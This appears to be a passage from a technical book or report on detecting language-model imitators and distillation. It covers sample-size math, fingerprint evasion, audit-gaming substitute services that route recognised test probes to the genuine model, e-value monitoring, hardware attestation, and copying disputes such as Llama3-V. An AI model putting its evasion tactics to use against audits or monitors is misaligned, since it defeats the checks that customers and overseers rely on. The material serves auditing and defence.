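Moore's imitator passes because the tester settled on the questions before the imitator's maker had finished. The tester can turn this around by drawing new questions after the imitator is complete. Suppose for simplicity that both systems always give the same answer to the same question, and that they disagree on a share $\delta$ of the questions the tester might ask. The imitator survives one random question with probability $1-\delta$ and survives $n$ independent questions with probability $(1-\delta)^n$. The tester exposes it with probability

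$$1-(1-\delta)^n.$$

The table shows how many questions the tester needs for a 95 percent chance.

| Share of questions with different answers | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

As a rule of thumb, a tester needs about $3/\delta$ random tries to be 95 percent sure of finding a mismatch. For the four-digit lock, which belongs in the last row, that means about 30,000 attempts to be 95 percent sure of opening it. This is more than the 10,000 needed to try every code once, because random choice produces repeats. If the systems' answers vary randomly, one mismatch doesn't show that the systems differ, and the tester needs a two-sample test with many more answers.

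The formula gives a 95 percent chance of exposure for 300 questions and a 1 percent disagreement, but only if the questions are new to the imitator. If its developer has already trained it on the right answers to those 300, the chance is zero. If instead the tester draws 300 questions from a large public collection, and the imitator has learned the answers to a random nine-tenths of it, the disagreement falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and the chance of exposure falls from 95 to 26 percent.

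A tester may keep the questions secret while the developer knows what kind of questions to expect. The developer can then collect the original's answers to similar questions and train the imitator on them. Suppose the developer picks the imitator from $H$ possible programs and it matches the original on $N$ random questions. An imitator that disagreed on a share $\delta$ of questions would have had a chance of only $(1-\delta)^N$ of matching them all. Allowing for all $H$ programs, it follows with probability at least $1-\eta$ that

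$$\delta \leq \frac{\ln H + \ln(1/\eta)}{N}.$$

If an imitator with 1,000 yes-or-no settings has matched the original on 100,000 answers, we can be 95 percent confident that it disagrees with the original on at most about 0.7 percent of questions. If it disagreed that often, about 430 new questions would probably expose it. In this example, the developer needed more than 200 times as many answers as the tester. For a language model with billions of weights, the formula gives no useful guarantee, although trained networks often do much better than such limits suggest.

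An imitator is easiest to catch when its developer doesn't know what kind of questions the tester will ask. Suppose it disagrees with the original on 0.05 percent of everyday requests, and all the disagreements concern one topic that makes up 0.1 percent of those requests. A tester would need about 6,000 everyday requests for a 95 percent chance of exposing it, but only five questions about that topic, because the imitator disagrees with the original on half of them. But the tester doesn't know where the imitator is weak, and a badly chosen topic may reveal nothing. Experiments are needed to find out how well imitators do when they adapt to a tester's habits, and how testers can respond.

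### Imitators that matched style but not ability

A 2023 experiment showed how much the choice of questions can matter. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and ability, this training closed little or none of the gap between the open models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered well.

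The human raters could recognise a confident, well-organised answer more easily than a correct one, and the imitators had learned to write confidently and organise their answers well. Training on 100,000 of ChatGPT's answers to a broad range of requests did not improve the imitators' accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Training on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions improved their accuracy considerably. A tester who used only factual questions could therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about two imitators of the same original, depending on which answers their developers had collected.

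The gap in ability is no longer a reliable sign of imitation. DeepSeek's student models learned much more from R1 than its style. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the student with 7 billion weights solved 55.5 percent of the problems, while R1 solved 79.8 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9.3 percent. Most of the student models trained by Rawat and colleagues also improved at mathematics.

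These results are consistent with the 2023 findings. The later students started from much stronger models, as Gudibande and colleagues had recommended, and learned from long worked solutions to the kinds of problems their developers tested them on. How well the training data cover a subject still seems to matter. The same 7-billion-weight student scored 92.8 percent on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3 percent, but on a set of programming problems called LiveCodeBench it scored 37.6 percent to R1's 65.9. Programming would therefore help a tester tell the two apart better than school mathematics would. The best subject might be different for a larger student or one with different training data.

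### When two systems behave identically

All of these ways to catch an imitator depend on some input to which it responds differently. If there is none, nothing the tester does with questions and answers will help. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the answer distributions of the original and the imitator, and suppose they are equal for every question after every possible conversation. The tester may choose each question in the light of all the earlier answers. The probability of a complete transcript with the original is

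$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} A(x_i \mid \text{earlier exchanges})\; P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{earlier exchanges}),$$

where $A$ describes how the tester chooses questions. Replacing $P$ with $Q$ changes nothing, so every transcript is equally likely with either system. Any rule for reaching a verdict will therefore accuse both equally often. A test with a 5 percent false-positive rate will detect this imitator 5 percent of the time.

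Nearly identical systems are almost as hard to tell apart as identical ones. Suppose that, for any question and any set of possible answers, the two systems' probabilities of giving an answer in that set differ by at most $\tau$. A tester who asks $n$ questions, and who starts with no reason to favour either system, can identify which one they are questioning with probability at most $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{n\tau}{2}$. If $\tau$ is one in 10,000 and the tester asks 1,000 questions, the limit is 55 percent.

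Different machines can behave identically. The one-button machine has an equivalent with three states, which outputs A, B and A and then returns to its second state. It produces ABABAB forever, and no number of presses will reveal the extra state. More practical examples are a relay that forwards every question unaltered to the original, and an unauthorised copy of the original's weights that runs with the same software and settings. To tell either from the original, an investigator would need other evidence, such as the provider's server records or access to the computers that run the model.

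## What happens when both sides adapt

Most imitators respond differently from the original to some questions, so testers can still expose them by asking those questions. But a developer who knows how testers choose and score their questions can train an imitator for that test, and the testers can then change it. The table shows how each side might respond to the other.

| Tester's move | Imitator's reply |
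|---|---|
| Publish a fixed list of questions | Learn the original's answers to them |
| Draw new questions of the same kind | Learn to answer that kind of question as the original would |
| Hide the questions among ordinary requests | Imitate everyday answers too, or substitute only some of the time |
| Combine several unlike tests | Train for all of them |
| Set tasks that only a strong model can do | Build a stronger imitator |
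| Demand evidence from the provider's computers | Refuse to supply it |

Most of these moves make imitation more expensive. A provider who substitutes a cheap model to save money has no reason to continue once disguising the substitute costs more than the substitution saves.

### Small models trained to pass as larger ones

In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) studied a provider who sells a large model but serves a smaller one trained to resemble it. They assumed the provider knows how the customer scores answers and what kind of questions to expect, but not the exact questions. They used a small and a large model from each of three families (Gemma, Qwen2 and Phi-3) and ran three tests. The table shows how often each test accepted a system as the large model.

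| System | LLMmap | Sun and colleagues' classifier | Gao and colleagues' two-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, unadapted | 4–12% | 7–29% | 7–43% |
| Small model, adapted | 76–95% | 59–71% | 23–60% |
| Genuine large model | 81–92% | 77–99% | 97–100% |

LLMmap barely distinguished the adapted models from the genuine ones. In the Gemma family, it accepted the imitator 95 percent of the time and the original 92 percent.

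Adaptation accounts for only some of the acceptances in the two-sample results, because this test already accepted many small models that nobody had adapted. The researchers gave it only ten answers to a single question, and ran 30 trials. For Qwen2, adaptation raised acceptances from 10 to 12. With 1,000 answers per audit, the test rejected every adapted model. Zhang and colleagues call that number impractical for frequent use. But Gao and colleagues' audits, with about 250 answers per test, cost a dollar or less, so many customers could afford an occasional larger one.

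LLMmap was less likely to mistake an imitator for the original when the original was a larger model from another family, accepting the imitator in only 0 to 6 percent of trials. Sun and colleagues' classifier accepted these imitators 95 to 97 percent of the time. It was trained to separate the large model from the small one as it was before adaptation, so it may have relied on obvious differences between the families that adaptation removed.

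The largest model in the study had 14 billion weights, so the results don't show how well a provider could imitate a frontier-scale model.

### Hiding an owner's marks

An owner looking for a stolen model faces a similar opponent. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) considers a host who has the weights of the owner's model and sells access to it. The paper assumes that the host knows the owner's method for identifying the model but not the secret random choices used in it, can change the model freely, and has no other model as good.

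Of the ten schemes examined, seven plant secret questions and answers, two use probes built from the original's weights, and one uses a watermark. For eight of the ten, including Russinovich and colleagues' secret questions, the host escaped detection on every question the owner asked. It escaped on 94 percent of questions for a scheme called EditMF and 65 percent for the watermark. The model remained almost as useful to customers as before.

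Because a mark in a stolen model can be hidden, a negative result is much weaker evidence of innocence. Hiding a mark does not put one into an innocent model, so a positive result is as strong evidence of copying as before.

Nasery and colleagues urge designers to plan for a hostile host from the start. They found four weaknesses that designers could try to avoid. Many schemes require the planted answer word for word, and many marked models give it with unusually high confidence. Some secret questions look like gibberish. The patterns behind some marks show up in ordinary answers, where the host can study them.

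Accepting less exact answers makes evasion harder or more damaging to the model, but it also produces more false positives. Suppose the looser standard raises an innocent model's chance of matching each secret answer from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Under Russinovich and colleagues' rule of two matches out of ten, the false-positive rate rises from about 4.5 to about 430 per 100,000.

### Fresh questions, and fresh kinds of question

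New questions expose an imitator that has only memorised the old ones, as the fresh-question formula showed. But the adapted models in Zhang and colleagues' study still passed LLMmap on questions they had not trained on, because the new questions resembled the old ones.

Changing the kind of question sometimes worked better. The researchers also adapted models to ordinary conversation requests, and LLMmap, which uses very different questions, accepted these as the original in 0 to 35 percent of trials. The reverse was less reliable, as models adapted to LLMmap's questions passed Sun and colleagues' classifier, which uses answers to ordinary requests, 15 to 71 percent of the time. A tester therefore can't assume that an unfamiliar kind of question will catch an imitator.

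One of the paper's theorems suggests why variety helps. It treats one layer of a network as multiplication by a matrix, and considers an imitator's maker who can adjust the small model's matrix in only $r$ independent directions. The smallest average squared error that the maker can achieve is at most

$$\lVert R \rVert^2 \sum_{i>r} \lambda_i,$$

where $R$ is the difference between the two models' matrices, $\lVert R \rVert$ measures its size, and $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ measure how much the questions vary in each direction, from most to least. Suppose the variation in four directions is 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the maker can adjust two. Only 2 of the 10 units remain in the sum. If the variation were 2.5 in every direction, 5 units would remain. The formula covers a single layer and gives an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't guarantee that varied questions will expose an imitator. It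 does show that a narrow set of questions makes imitation cheap.

New questions take more work than stored ones because the tester has to get the original model's answers to them, which requires access to the original. The provider can record every question it receives, so a question is most useful the first time the tester uses it.

Secrecy also makes an audit harder to trust. Zhang and colleagues argue that a credible audit must disclose its methods and the questions it draws on. As a compromise, the tester can publish the rule for generating questions and a hash of the chosen list before the audit, and the list itself afterwards. Anyone can then check that the tester did not pick the questions after seeing the answers. The provider will know the questions by then, so the next audit needs a new list.

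### Probes that look like ordinary use

A provider that can recognise a test doesn't need to train an imitator. Zhang and colleagues tried a service that sent anything resembling an LLMmap probe to the genuine large model and everything else to the small one. LLMmap accepted this service as genuine in 35 to 70 percent of trials. Sun and colleagues' classifier, which used ordinary requests, caught the service exactly as often as it caught the small model alone.

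Answers to ordinary questions usually reveal less about the model, so the tester needs more of them. The pattern of requests can also show the provider that it is being tested. If a new account sends the same ordinary question 250 times in an hour, the provider may guess the purpose. The tester can spread the requests over several accounts and a longer period. Alternatively, a customer can use answers from its normal work and send some of the same requests to the original for comparison.

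A provider can still evade the test by using another model for only some answers, chosen at random, because the tester then needs far more answers to detect the substitution. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), a paper on identity tests for coding agents, separates claims about a service as a whole from claims about where each request goes, and warns that evidence for one does not prove the other.

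### Several unlike tests together

Zhang and colleagues report the best of six adapted models for each test and family, so the acceptance rates for adapted models in the table above come from several imitators. The Gemma model that passed LLMmap 95 percent of the time passed Sun and colleagues' classifier only 31 percent of the time and the two-sample test 13 percent of the time.

The researchers also built imitators meant to pass all three tests. The next table shows how often each imitator and each genuine model would pass all three if the test results were independent.

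| Family | Imitator passes all three | Genuine model passes all three |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 8% | 91% |
| Qwen2 | 12% | 77% |
| Phi-3 | 21% | 68% |

Combining the tests exposes most of the imitators, but at these settings it would also reject almost a third of the genuine Phi-3 services. The tester can reduce these false positives by making each test more lenient, but the combined tests will then catch fewer imitators. Adding tests that measure nearly the same thing helps little, because an imitator that passes one will tend to pass the others.

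Collecting more answers also helps. Sun and colleagues' classifier accepted 98.8 percent of the genuine Gemma model's answers and 58.5 percent of the best imitator's. Suppose a tester collects 20 answers and requires the classifier to accept at least 17. If the results for different answers are independent, the genuine model will almost always pass and the imitator will pass about 1 percent of the time. For Phi-3, the rates were much closer, at 77.2 and 64.0 percent. By the sample-size formula, the tester would need about 180 answers from each system.

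### Tasks at the edge of the original's ability

Adaptation changed how the small models answered the tests but had little effect on what they could do. The table shows their scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. The last column gives an estimate of how many problems the tester must give each system, based on the sample-size formula with 5 percent significance and 80 percent power.

| Family | Adapted small model | Genuine large model | Problems needed |
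|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 8.7% | 49.6% | 16 |
| Qwen2 | 55.8% | 72.9% | 120 |
| Phi-3 | 78.0% | 85.5% | 410 |

The best problems are ones that the original often solves and the imitator rarely does. If both solve nearly all of the problems, or almost none, their scores do little to distinguish them. On MMLU, the general-knowledge test, the two Gemma models scored only 21 percentage points apart, so the tester would need about 90 questions rather than 16.

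Hard tasks cost more to run because the answers tend to be long and someone has to mark them correctly. The tester also has to find new tasks as models improve. An imitator can pass if it has learned the answers to published problems, or if it is nearly as capable as the original in the subject tested, as some distilled students and compressed copies are. A provider might forward hard requests to the original and answer easy ones with a cheaper model. Customers would then get the original for their hard requests but overpay for the rest.

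### Continuous monitoring with e-values

A provider that passes an audit today can substitute another model tomorrow, so a customer may want to keep testing. But each repeat of an ordinary test adds another chance of a false alarm. If an honest provider faces an independent test every day at the 5 percent significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79 percent.

*E-values* let the tester check as often as necessary without losing control of the false-positive rate. An e-value is a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the provider is honest. The tester starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by a new e-value after each answer:

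$$W_n = E_1 \times E_2 \times \cdots \times E_n.$$

Each e-value must still average at most 1 given everything that came before it. Then, if the provider is honest,

$$P(W_n \geq 1/\alpha \text{ for any } n) \leq \alpha.$$

For a 5 percent false-positive rate over the whole period, the tester raises an alarm when the score reaches 20.

The score works like the money of a gambler who bets against the provider's honesty at fair odds. If the provider is honest, the gambler will seldom turn one dollar into 20. Gemma, for example, answers "3" in 94 percent of fresh conversations when asked for a random digit. A tester who suspects a substitute that does so in 80 percent can use as the e-value the probability of the observed answer under the substitute divided by its probability under Gemma. A 3 multiplies the score by $0.80/0.94 \approx 0.85$, and any other digit multiplies it by $0.20/0.06 \approx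 3.33$. For the real Gemma, the average multiplier is $0.94 \times (0.80/0.94) + 0.06 \times (0.20/0.06) = 1$, which the definition of an e-value allows.

| Answer | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score afterwards | 0.85 | 2.84 | 9.46 | 8.05 | 6.85 | 22.83 |

The sixth answer takes the score above 20, so the tester raises an alarm. Without that last 7, the tester could have continued the test.

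The method is less effective if the tester guesses badly about how the substitute behaves. If the substitute answered 3 in 92 percent of conversations, the score would tend to shrink and the tester would probably never raise the alarm. E-values also usually require more answers than a test with a number of answers fixed in advance, but they let the tester stop at any time.

Leshin and colleagues' monitoring system sends an endpoint 800 very short requests every few hours and compares the first token of each reply with those in a stored baseline. It converts the resulting p-values into e-values, which accumulate as evidence of a change. After an alarm, the latest replies become the new baseline.

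In controlled trials, the system detected changes of model family, version, numerical precision and serving software at the first check after the change. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It raised no false alarms, but the paper doesn't report the number of trials. Every check uses the same baseline, so an unusual baseline could distort all of them in the same direction. The paper doesn't explain how its calculation allows for this.

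Checking every four hours would take 4,800 requests a day. Monitoring can't reveal a substitution that began before the tester collected the baseline, unless the baseline comes from a trusted copy of the original. Because the system always uses the same prompts, a provider might learn to recognise them. Changing the prompts would help, but then the tester would need new baseline answers.

An alarm doesn't show what caused the change in behaviour. In November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's Kimi K2 service set off an alarm, while checks of the service run by Moonshot, the model's creator, set off none. It is useful for customers to know that DeepInfra's service was unstable, but the instability does not prove that the company substituted another model.

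### Evidence from the provider's computers

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* acknowledges that its behavioural evidence can neither establish that two models share weights nor authenticate the whole route between a customer and a remote model. Evidence from the computer that runs the model can establish more.

*Hardware attestation* relies on a chip with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The chip hashes the software and weights it has loaded and signs the hash. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one the original's developer published. Even a small change to the weights would change the hash, so a compressed copy would fail this comparison. The signature must also cover the encrypted connection to the customer, or a provider could show a signed hash from one machine and send answers from another.

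The provider needs suitable chips, and the developer has to approve every version of the software and weights that an honest provider may use. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Someone who extracts the secret key or tampers with the chip while it runs can defeat the check.

With a *cryptographic proof of inference*, the customer does not have to trust a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that binds it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then sends, with each answer, a mathematical proof that those weights produced the answer from the customer's question.

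This can work because checking a calculation is often much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose a provider claims that $C$ is the product of two matrices $A$ and $B$, each with 1,000 rows and columns. Computing the product in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. To check it, the customer can choose a random list $r$ of zeros and ones and test whether

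$$A(Br) = Cr,$$

which takes about three million. If $C$ is wrong, each random list exposes the error at least half the time, so 20 lists leave less than one chance in a million of missing it. In this example the customer has to see the matrices, whereas a cryptographic proof can keep them secret.

Producing such a proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, so it is hard to do for every request to a large model. If the model samples randomly when generating an answer, the provider must also prove that it did not choose the random numbers to suit itself. The provider could reduce the computation by proving only a random selection of answers, as long as it has to commit to every answer before learning which ones the customer will check.

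Attestation and proofs establish which weights produced an answer but not how a developer trained them, so an owner who suspects distillation still needs other evidence.

### Making cheating unprofitable

A contract can deter substitution even if the test sometimes misses it. In *Pay for the Second-Best Service*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study dishonest providers using game theory, the mathematics of how people respond to one another's choices. Zhang and colleagues describe their proposal as an auditing mechanism.

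The basic calculation is simple. Suppose cheating saves the provider an amount $s$ between audits, an audit detects it with probability $d$, and an honest provider fails with probability $\alpha$. A penalty $F$ for failing makes honesty more profitable if

$$(d-\alpha)F > s.$$

If cheating saves a provider $1,000 a month, and a monthly audit catches 40 percent of cheats and wrongly fails 3 percent of honest providers, the penalty for failing must exceed about $2,700 to make cheating less profitable than honesty. At that penalty, an honest provider would lose about $80 a month on average to false positives, and would probably charge customers more to cover it.

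Contract penalties cannot deter cheating if the test fails honest providers as often as dishonest ones. LLMmap rejected the best Gemma imitator in 5 percent of trials and the genuine model in 8 percent. A penalty for each rejection would therefore fall more often on honest providers, and raising it would increase the incentive to cheat.

Penalties also work only if the customer can identify the provider and the provider has money to lose. An anonymous reseller can close one account and open another. Even an established company may dispute the result, since a different temperature setting or hidden instructions can make the genuine model fail a two-sample test.

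### Cutting off the imitator's data

Owners can also try to keep their models' outputs away from imitators. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have reduced the data distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

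Anthropic's measures mainly protect Claude's reasoning traces. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, they include a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract the reasoning, as well as bans, usage limits and charges for blocked requests. On several recent Claude models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can use it in later requests, which makes stolen transcripts harder to use after a ban.

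The Tribune reports that Anthropic has turned away significant revenue because of these defences. They can also block innocent requests. Anthropic says its classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent. If that is the share of innocent requests it flags, a service that receives ten million of them a day could wrongly block up to 10,000 daily.

Anthropic measured the 90 to 99 percent reduction on its own platform. It can count only the extraction it detects, so distillers who learned to avoid detection would make the reduction look larger than it was. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that attempts to recover hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2 percent of the time against those of GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates come from an internal test with automated attackers, so they don't show how much data outsiders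 still obtain.

Distillers can adapt too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that one developer the company accused in February 2026 had switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign actors have also bought logs of conversations from legitimate accounts, which a model's owner can't easily stop by blocking suspicious requests. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, and that governments may need broader policies.

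Another approach is to change the original's outputs so that students learn less from them. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) alters the original's token probabilities to make its reasoning less useful for training, and reports that the original keeps its performance. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), however, says that the leading methods significantly weaken the original as well. It also proposes rival methods, so an independent comparison would be useful.

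Hiding a model's reasoning may do little to stop an imitator from passing a behavioural test. Zhang and colleagues' imitators succeeded even when they had learned only from the large models' ordinary responses, which every customer can see. Without the reasoning, an imitator may be less likely to match the original's ability, so difficult tasks could become more useful to testers. But hidden reasoning also makes distillation harder for outsiders to detect, as Rawat and colleagues found with R1.

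## From a test result to an accusation

An accurate test can still produce many false accusations if few of the models it examines are copies. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 models, 50 of which were trained on its own model's outputs. The test detects 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. On average, it will flag 45 of those 50 and 9.5 of the other 950, so roughly one accusation in six will be false.

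The same reasoning applies to a single suspect. If $\pi$ is the probability of copying before the test, $d$ is the test's power and $\alpha$ is its false-positive rate, the odds of copying after a positive result are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{d}{\alpha}.$$

In the example, the result multiplies the odds by 90, from 1:19 to about 4.7:1. The table shows how much the answer depends on the prior probability and the false positive rate when the power is 90 percent.

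| Probability of copying before the test | After a positive result, with 1% false positives | After a positive result, with 15% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 31% | 3% |
| 5% | 83% | 24% |
| 50% | 99% | 86% |

The case in the last column is a realistic worry. Rawat and colleagues' test did worse than that with unfamiliar teachers, making 5 false accusations in 19 trials.

The probability, before the test, that the suspect is an imitation has to come from other evidence, such as records showing that the suspect's developer collected the original's answers. If the accuser chose the suspect because it sounded like the original, a test of style isn't wholly new evidence.

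Testing more candidates makes a false alarm more likely. If a tester checks a suspect against 20 candidate teachers, none of which it learned from, and each test has a 1 percent false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.99^{20}$, or 18 percent, assuming the errors are independent. Lowering the rate to 0.05 percent per candidate keeps that chance below 1 percent, but the test will then miss more real students. Someone who reads about one striking match therefore needs to know how many other comparisons the accuser made.

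### Innocent explanations for a real resemblance

More probes reduce the role of luck, but they don't help if two models really are alike for an innocent reason.

One such reason is shared training data. A tester can check for it with control models trained on the same material, but developers seldom publish their training data, so the tester may not know which models would make fair controls.

To check whether the two models have a *common teacher*, the accuser can compare the suspect with other models too. A suspect that resembles a third model more than the original may have learned from that model instead. This only works if the accuser can query the third model, which is impossible if a company keeps it for internal use.

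*Model outputs on the public web* are harder to rule out. In one of Rawat and colleagues' checks, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher, so a sensitive test might also respond to answers that a developer collected by accident. But those examples came at the end of training, while answers from the web would be a tiny part of a much larger collection. An owner can strengthen the case by planting a mark only in answers sent to suspicious accounts. A suspect model that carries the mark could plausibly have picked it up from the web only if those customers published their answers.

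Developers can also buy the original's answers without contacting its owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. A model trained this way might behave just like one whose developer had collected the answers itself.

Testing a model's answers cannot rule out licensed use, such as Cursor's authorised use of Kimi in Composer 2. 林 (2026) notes in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that DeepSeek's documentation for R1 expressly allows developers to train other models by distillation. To prove wrongdoing, the accuser has to show the licence or terms of service and explain how the developer broke them.

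### Which model copied the other

Similarity between two models doesn't show which one imitated the other. The share of matching tokens that Nikolić and colleagues measure is the same whichever model the tester calls the parent, and the maximum mean discrepancy doesn't change if the tester swaps $P$ and $Q$. If such a test supports developer A's complaint against B, it supports B's complaint against A equally well. Rawat and colleagues' score isn't symmetric, because it measures how the suspect changed from an earlier version, but the tester needs that version to compute it.

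*Release dates* help if one model existed long before the other. They are less useful for models released a few weeks apart, since the later model may have been in development first and outsiders may have had early access to it. Providers also update models without changing their names, so the tester has to find out when the tested version was released.

A *sealed commitment* gives better evidence of dates. Before release, a developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, or of some secret questions and the model's answers to them. Revealing the contents later proves that the developer had them when the hash was published. But a thief can also publish a hash of stolen weights, so an early date doesn't prove who created the model.

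### Probes that innocent models also pass

A dishonest owner can register misleading probes well in advance, such as 100 questions like "What is the capital of France?" together with its model's answers. Any competent rival model will match nearly all of those answers, and the owner can present the result as proof of copying.

Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, tried a similar trick on image classifiers. They altered photographs so that the owner's model would classify them with unusually high confidence. Independent models also became more confident about these pictures, and their outputs moved closer to the owner's. For one established method, tested on models that recognise dog breeds, the average distance to independent models fell from 0.131 to 0.093. The average distance to real copies was 0.108, so a cut-off loose enough to catch a typical copy would also wrongly flag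 a typical independent model.

FIT-Print requires the owner to choose a target pattern, such as a logo made of 16 by 16 black and white squares. The owner adjusts a set of images until the model's outputs, converted into 256 yes-or-no values, reproduce the logo. The owner then registers the model, the images and the logo with a third party, which records the date. To test a suspect model, the third party runs the images through it and counts the squares that differ from the logo.

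With the researchers' settings, up to 80 wrong squares still count as a match. If an innocent model got each square right half the time, independently of the others, the chance of a match would be

$$\sum_{d=0}^{80} \binom{256}{d}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{256} < 10^{-9}.$$

FIT-Print recognised all 48 reused models in the main experiment and raised no false alarms in 144 comparisons with independent models. Five older methods that use only a model's outputs wrongly flagged between 4.0 and 39.6 percent of the independent models. In a simulated attack by a dishonest owner, tuning the images on independent models to make those models reproduce the logo had almost no effect.

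The one-in-a-billion figure accounts only for luck. An owner could also search for incriminating images, and the researchers have no formal proof that such a search must fail. The margin also shrinks when the tester sees only each model's top answer. In one version of the method, independent models then got 37 percent of the squares wrong on average, not far above the 32 percent limit. Most of the experiments used image classifiers, with only a small trial on two older language models, GPT-2 and BERT. The scheme also needs a trusted registry, which doesn't yet exist.

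Until one does, a judge can ask for a simpler check, in which someone other than the owner puts the same probes to several models that nobody suspects. If those models pass too, the probes are worthless as evidence.

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

Private training data can show which model copied the other, as it did in a 2024 dispute. In late May, three students, two of them Stanford undergraduates, released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. A Hugging Face user, pzc163, soon accused them of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University released the same month. The user set out the evidence in *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, a discussion on Hugging Face where MiniCPM's developers later added their own tests.

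The first clues were in the files. Llama3-V had the same structure and configuration as MiniCPM, with some variables renamed. It also split text into tokens the same way, including special tokens that MiniCPM's developers had added. According to the accuser, the students said they had taken this part from an older MiniCPM model, but that model's file was different. MiniCPM's developers found they could run Llama3-V with their own code after changing some names. This suggested that the models shared a design, though models with the same design can have different weights.

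The behavioural evidence was more specific. MiniCPM's developers had trained it to read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo slips, using images they had labelled themselves and not yet published. They tested several models on 1,000 of these images. Llama3-V gave exactly the same answer as MiniCPM on 87 percent of them, while no other pair of models had any answers in common.

The two models also misread many of the same images. Llama3-V misread 236 and MiniCPM misread 194, with 182 in common. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only about 46. Some of that overlap could be because certain images are hard to read. But the figures also imply that both models were right on about 752 images, so if they agreed on about 870, they gave the *same wrong answer* on nearly 120. That is stronger evidence of a connection than shared correct answers, because unrelated models are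 unlikely to make the same mistake.

The bamboo characters also indicated who had copied whom, since MiniCPM's developers had the unpublished images and the students had no known access to them. The developers suspected that Llama3-V was MiniCPM with small random changes to its weights. When they tested a copy of MiniCPM altered this way, its results were nearly identical to Llama3-V's.

The accusing side made all these measurements, but MiniCPM's developers posted a copy of Llama3-V's weights so that others could repeat the measurements. By then, Yicai Global reported, the students had hidden their model. The case ended with an admission that was unusually clear for a dispute about copying. According to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024), two of the students apologised on 3 June and admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers.

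### Accusations based on account records

The largest recent accusations rest on a different kind of evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's capabilities in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Its announcement doesn't describe any test of the models the three companies later released.

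Account records avoid some weaknesses of behavioural tests. They show who asked and who answered, so the direction of any copying is clear. Shared training data can make two models resemble each other, but it can't create a false record of a request. However, account records don't show what happened to the answers. Anthropic inferred what the answers were for mainly from huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at a few valuable skills. This pattern is suggestive, but a company might also send many similar prompts to evaluate Claude or run a product.

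Records and behavioural tests work better together. Before a behavioural test, reliable records could raise the estimated probability of copying from, say, 5 to 50 percent. They also show the owner which answers the suspect's developer collected, and having those answers made Sander and colleagues' watermark test much more sensitive.

Even if the companies did train on Claude's answers, the effect may have been small. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, argued in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next major model. But he estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, enough to improve a model meaningfully. Olmo 3's comparable training set had 20 billion.

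Lambert also cautioned against judging the benefit by the volume of answers collected. Training on a strong model's answers sometimes makes another model worse, and developers have to work out how to use them. Much of modern training also relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by being scored on its own attempts at tasks. Another model's answers can't replace that process. He considered Anthropic's concern fair but doubted that distillation was a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' progress.

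A positive behavioural test wouldn't settle that question, because a detectable trace may come from training that contributed very little to the model's ability. Rawat and colleagues could identify a teacher from the effects of about 1,000 answers, and Lambert considered a far larger number negligible for DeepSeek.

### The charges of September 2026

In September Anthropic published much larger figures and accused more companies. The table gives its counts for five of them.

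| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
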